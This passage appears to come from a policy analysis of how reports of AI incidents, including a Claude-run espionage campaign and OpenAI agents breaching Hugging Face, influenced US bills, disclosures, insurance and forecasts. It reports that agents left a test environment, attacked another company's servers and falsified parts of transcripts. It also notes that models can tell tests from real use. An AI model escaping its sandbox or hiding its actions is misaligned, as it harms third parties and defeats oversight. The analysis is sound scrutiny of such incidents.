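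In his written testimony, Graham gave the clearest account yet of the percentage. He said Claude had automated 80–90 per cent of the campaign's tasks, and that the operators had reviewed its output and directed it in the rest. He did not say how Anthropic had counted tasks, or whether they included building the attack framework. He also repeated Anthropic's caveats about false results and human approval, and told the committee that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques.

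The members who wanted to warn of the danger left most of this out. Josh Brecheen, one of the chairmen, said that complex attacks could now proceed with "little to no human interaction". Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, called the campaign the "first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country that we know of", and soon afterwards repeated the claim without "that we know of". "AI-powered" covers far more attacks than Anthropic's claim did, and three months earlier Anthropic had already reported an extortion campaign that used the same coding agent. Graham had described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may be American, but that hardly makes the campaign an attack on the country.

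Magaziner used the attack to argue against letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. But the spies had used an American model on American infrastructure, so they had not needed Chinese chips. Graham and another witness, the investor Michael Coates, made the better argument that Chinese laboratories with more computing power could build equally capable models without American safeguards. Shri Thanedar, another Democrat, had already condemned the chip sales in his opening remarks without mentioning Anthropic's report. The campaign gave opponents of the sales a new example, but there is no sign that it changed anybody's position.

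Any effect on legislation is even harder to find. The committee's press release listed two cybersecurity bills that the House passed that November. Their sponsor had introduced one in September and reintroduced the other in April, so neither could have come from a report published on 13 November. The report may have won them votes, but the committee offered no evidence of that.

Outside Congress, Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* used the campaign as the starting point for recommendations to the US government. CyberScoop reported in December that some lawmakers and executives agreed that era had begun, while other experts said the tools still fell short.

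### A bill older than its example

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest AI developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors called the danger "no longer theoretical", citing the Hugging Face breach and the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. They said the bill "addresses the problems caused by" both.

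The posted draft is dated 13 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out that this was before either company had announced anything about the breach. By OpenAI's account, it was also a week before the company knew that its own agents were responsible. The breach therefore cannot have inspired the draft. The headline of TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* gets the order of the announcements right, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the breach led to the bill.

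Lawmakers were already interested in incident reporting by then. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) notes that Moran had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a voluntary reporting system, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

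The breach mattered more as an argument for passing the Kill Switch Act. Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that Congress had to pass the bill that year because models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). His article *AI is already too powerful* (2026) opened with the breach and said the model had broken out to find the answers to its test. Twelve days later, the outside investigators reported that many of the agents could already produce those answers. The bill's case for a shutdown capability does not depend on the motive, but the published argument still contains the explanation given in July.

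### Would the breach have been reportable?

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a company 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary after becoming aware of it. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify. The breach arguably fits two of the four kinds of event that count as covered incidents.

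| Trigger in the draft | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down | None reported |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | No deaths, and no reported loss of that size |
| Hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguable, because agents falsified small parts of some transcripts |
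| Loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | Very likely |

However, all four apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test of their hacking ability, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

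A regulator could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the agents had left theirs. On this reading, the exclusion would cover what the agents did inside the test but not what they did on another company's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft does not define and which need not be controlled. OpenAI would probably have had the stronger argument on the wording, although a court might give some weight to the sponsors' statement that they meant to address this incident. That statement also refers to future incidents involving a "deployed" model, but the model that carried out most of the activity in this one was a research prototype.

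There is a good reason to exclude tests. Developers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding their actions, and having to report every time a model does so would overwhelm the regulator with reports and might discourage testing. But the exclusion could be limited to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. As drafted, it would also give Anthropic an argument for not reporting the three incidents it found in its old logs.

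The 22 July draft of a rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident", with no exclusion for tests. The draft excludes tests only from the item on models that deceive their developers, and only if the test was designed to elicit deception. The breach would be much more likely to be reportable under that list. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, told Nextgov/FCW that the attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents.

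Under the Kill Switch Act, the public might never learn about a reported breach. The draft exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws, and Congress would not have to be told about an incident unless the Secretary had issued an emergency order. Confidentiality might make companies more candid, but incident databases would still depend on news reports and on what companies chose to publish.

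### How a scientific assessment used threat reports

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on advanced AI, after a summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report lists further evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks among the year's main developments, and gives the source as "security analyses by AI companies" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

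The writers handled these sources carefully. They told readers where the evidence came from and wrote that attackers were using AI tools "to assist in" cyber operations, which is a much weaker claim than saying an AI had orchestrated one. But "more evidence" may partly mean that companies published more threat reports. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were also among the industry reviewers, although the writers had full control over the content.

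Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The researchers write that harm from scams, fraud and similar misuse is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Policymakers therefore could not learn from the assessment how fast such misuse is growing.

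### What companies told investors

Companies' risk disclosures are one way to check what they took from the record. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether these disclosures covered the kinds of harm that AI systems went on to cause.

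The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, along with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had made or used the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after the event, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

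| Disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies rarely seem to have changed their warnings because of an incident. After 5.2 per cent of incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk for the first time, though some companies may have had other reasons for doing so. Only 1 per cent of incidents led to a revision that referred to the incident. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

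Almost half of the valid matches rested on a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole. In January 2026, for example, Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", which the researchers classed as a hypothetical risk. Such a sentence would match many agent failures, but an investor could not learn from it how likely any of them was. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure depends on how broadly one defines a match. It falls from 50 to 42 per cent with seven categories of risk instead of 24, and to 26 per cent if a warning about any AI harm counts.

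Coverage varied most by kind of harm. Filings covered the type of risk in 67 per cent of system failures, which include errors and attacks, but in only 2 per cent of social harms, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose risks to themselves rather than harm to others.

The incidents come from databases built largely on news coverage, so the overall percentages describe only reported incidents. Suppose a collection holds 100 system failures and 100 social harms. At the rates above, filings would cover 69 of the 200, or about 35 per cent. If security firms then publicised another 100 system failures, filings would cover 136 of 300, or 45 per cent, even though companies had disclosed nothing new. This problem affects the comparison between the two kinds of harm less than it affects the overall percentage.

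Allmendinger and colleagues removed some of the errors from the databases. They checked whether each OECD record involved actual harm and an AI system, and merged records of the same event. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents, no source gave a starting date, so they used the date in the database. Their results held with either kind of date.

### When reports rise by half

Incident counts are an even weaker guide to trends. The number of reported incidents equals the number of true incidents multiplied by the share that somebody reports:

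reported incidents = true incidents × share reported

Suppose a database records 400 agent incidents one year and 600 the next, an increase of 50 per cent. If the share of incidents reported rose from 4 to 5 per cent, true incidents rose by only 20 per cent, from 10,000 to 12,000. If the share fell instead, true incidents could have risen much more steeply.

| Share reported, first year | Share reported, second year | True incidents, first year | True incidents, second year | Change |
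|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 10,000 | 12,000 | +20% |
| 4% | 4% | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |
| 4% | 3% | 10,000 | 20,000 | +100% |

The formula assumes that every record describes a different real incident. If 60 of the second year's 600 records were duplicates or laboratory demonstrations, only 540 would remain, and the true increase at a 5 per cent reporting rate would be 8 per cent.

The share of incidents that a public database records can change a great deal, as it did for driverless cars. From 2024 to 2025, the number of crash reports required by American regulators nearly doubled, while the number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database stayed the same. By this rough comparison, the database's share fell by about half, and anyone who relied on the database would have seen no increase. AI agents have no comparable mandatory count, so nobody knows what share of their incidents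 is reported in any year.

Insurers need such numbers to set prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build an insurance market for AI agents. An appendix divides an index of incidents by an index of how much people use advanced AI, and discusses the biases in both. Dividing by usage matters because a rise in incidents may only reflect wider use. If true incidents rose by 20 per cent while usage doubled, incidents per use would fall by 40 per cent.

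Two biases affect the number of reported incidents in opposite ways. Attention raises the share reported, because a famous breach prompts researchers to search their logs and editors to run stories they would once have ignored. Underreporting can also grow, because failures stop being news once agents are common, and companies may settle with customers privately. Both could happen in the same year, with dramatic attacks becoming more visible while routine mistakes become less visible. Nobody can assume that the two biases cancel out without measuring each separately.

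Trout and colleagues also write that the worst incidents appear to be getting worse, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. They may be right, but the worst case in a growing collection tends to become more extreme even if the typical incident does not. With more users and more reporters watching, rare disasters are more likely to occur and to be noticed.

The paper recommends that insurers pool private claims with public reports, and that governments require disclosure of severe incidents. Claims data would help because insurers have to decide whether a loss really happened before paying for it, but would leave out uninsured losses. Many of the paper's contributors work for insurers or related firms, which would benefit from a larger market, but the shortage of data is real.

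### Forecasts of harm and forecasts of ability

Forecasts of how often agents will hurt someone, or how much the damage will cost, need incident data, and errors in the trend compound over time. A forecaster who projects 50 per cent annual growth for three years will expect 3.4 times as many incidents, while one who projects 20 per cent will expect 1.7 times as many. Both could start from the same database and differ only in what they assume about reporting.

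Capability forecasts estimate what AI systems will be able to do, which researchers can test directly. METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, gives models tasks and compares their results with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The calculation doesn't use incident reports, so a false "first" in a database cannot change the result.

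The same is largely true of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that shortened its timelines that month. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports a unanimous judgment that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. That estimate is limited by what the laboratory lets outsiders see, but it does not depend on a count of agent failures.

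A distorted record could still affect such forecasts indirectly. A report that an AI ran 90 per cent of an espionage campaign might lead a forecaster to overestimate current abilities, although direct tests should carry much more weight. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that evaluators may miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Lawmakers also cite incidents when they propose controls, so incidents could affect the chance of the slowdown that the AI Futures Project set aside.

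Insurers have reason to use both loss records and performance tests. Trout and colleagues argue that AI systems change so quickly that records of past losses will always lag behind them, and suggest using test scores to help set prices. But test scores don't measure how many customers will switch off an agent's approval prompts or how many criminals will try to attack it. To estimate those, insurers need records of what has happened to real customers.

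None of the studies described here measures how much an exaggerated or missing incident has changed a law, an insurance price or a forecast. Researchers could test the effect on forecasts by giving one group of forecasters the original accounts of several incidents and another group the corrected versions, then comparing their predictions.
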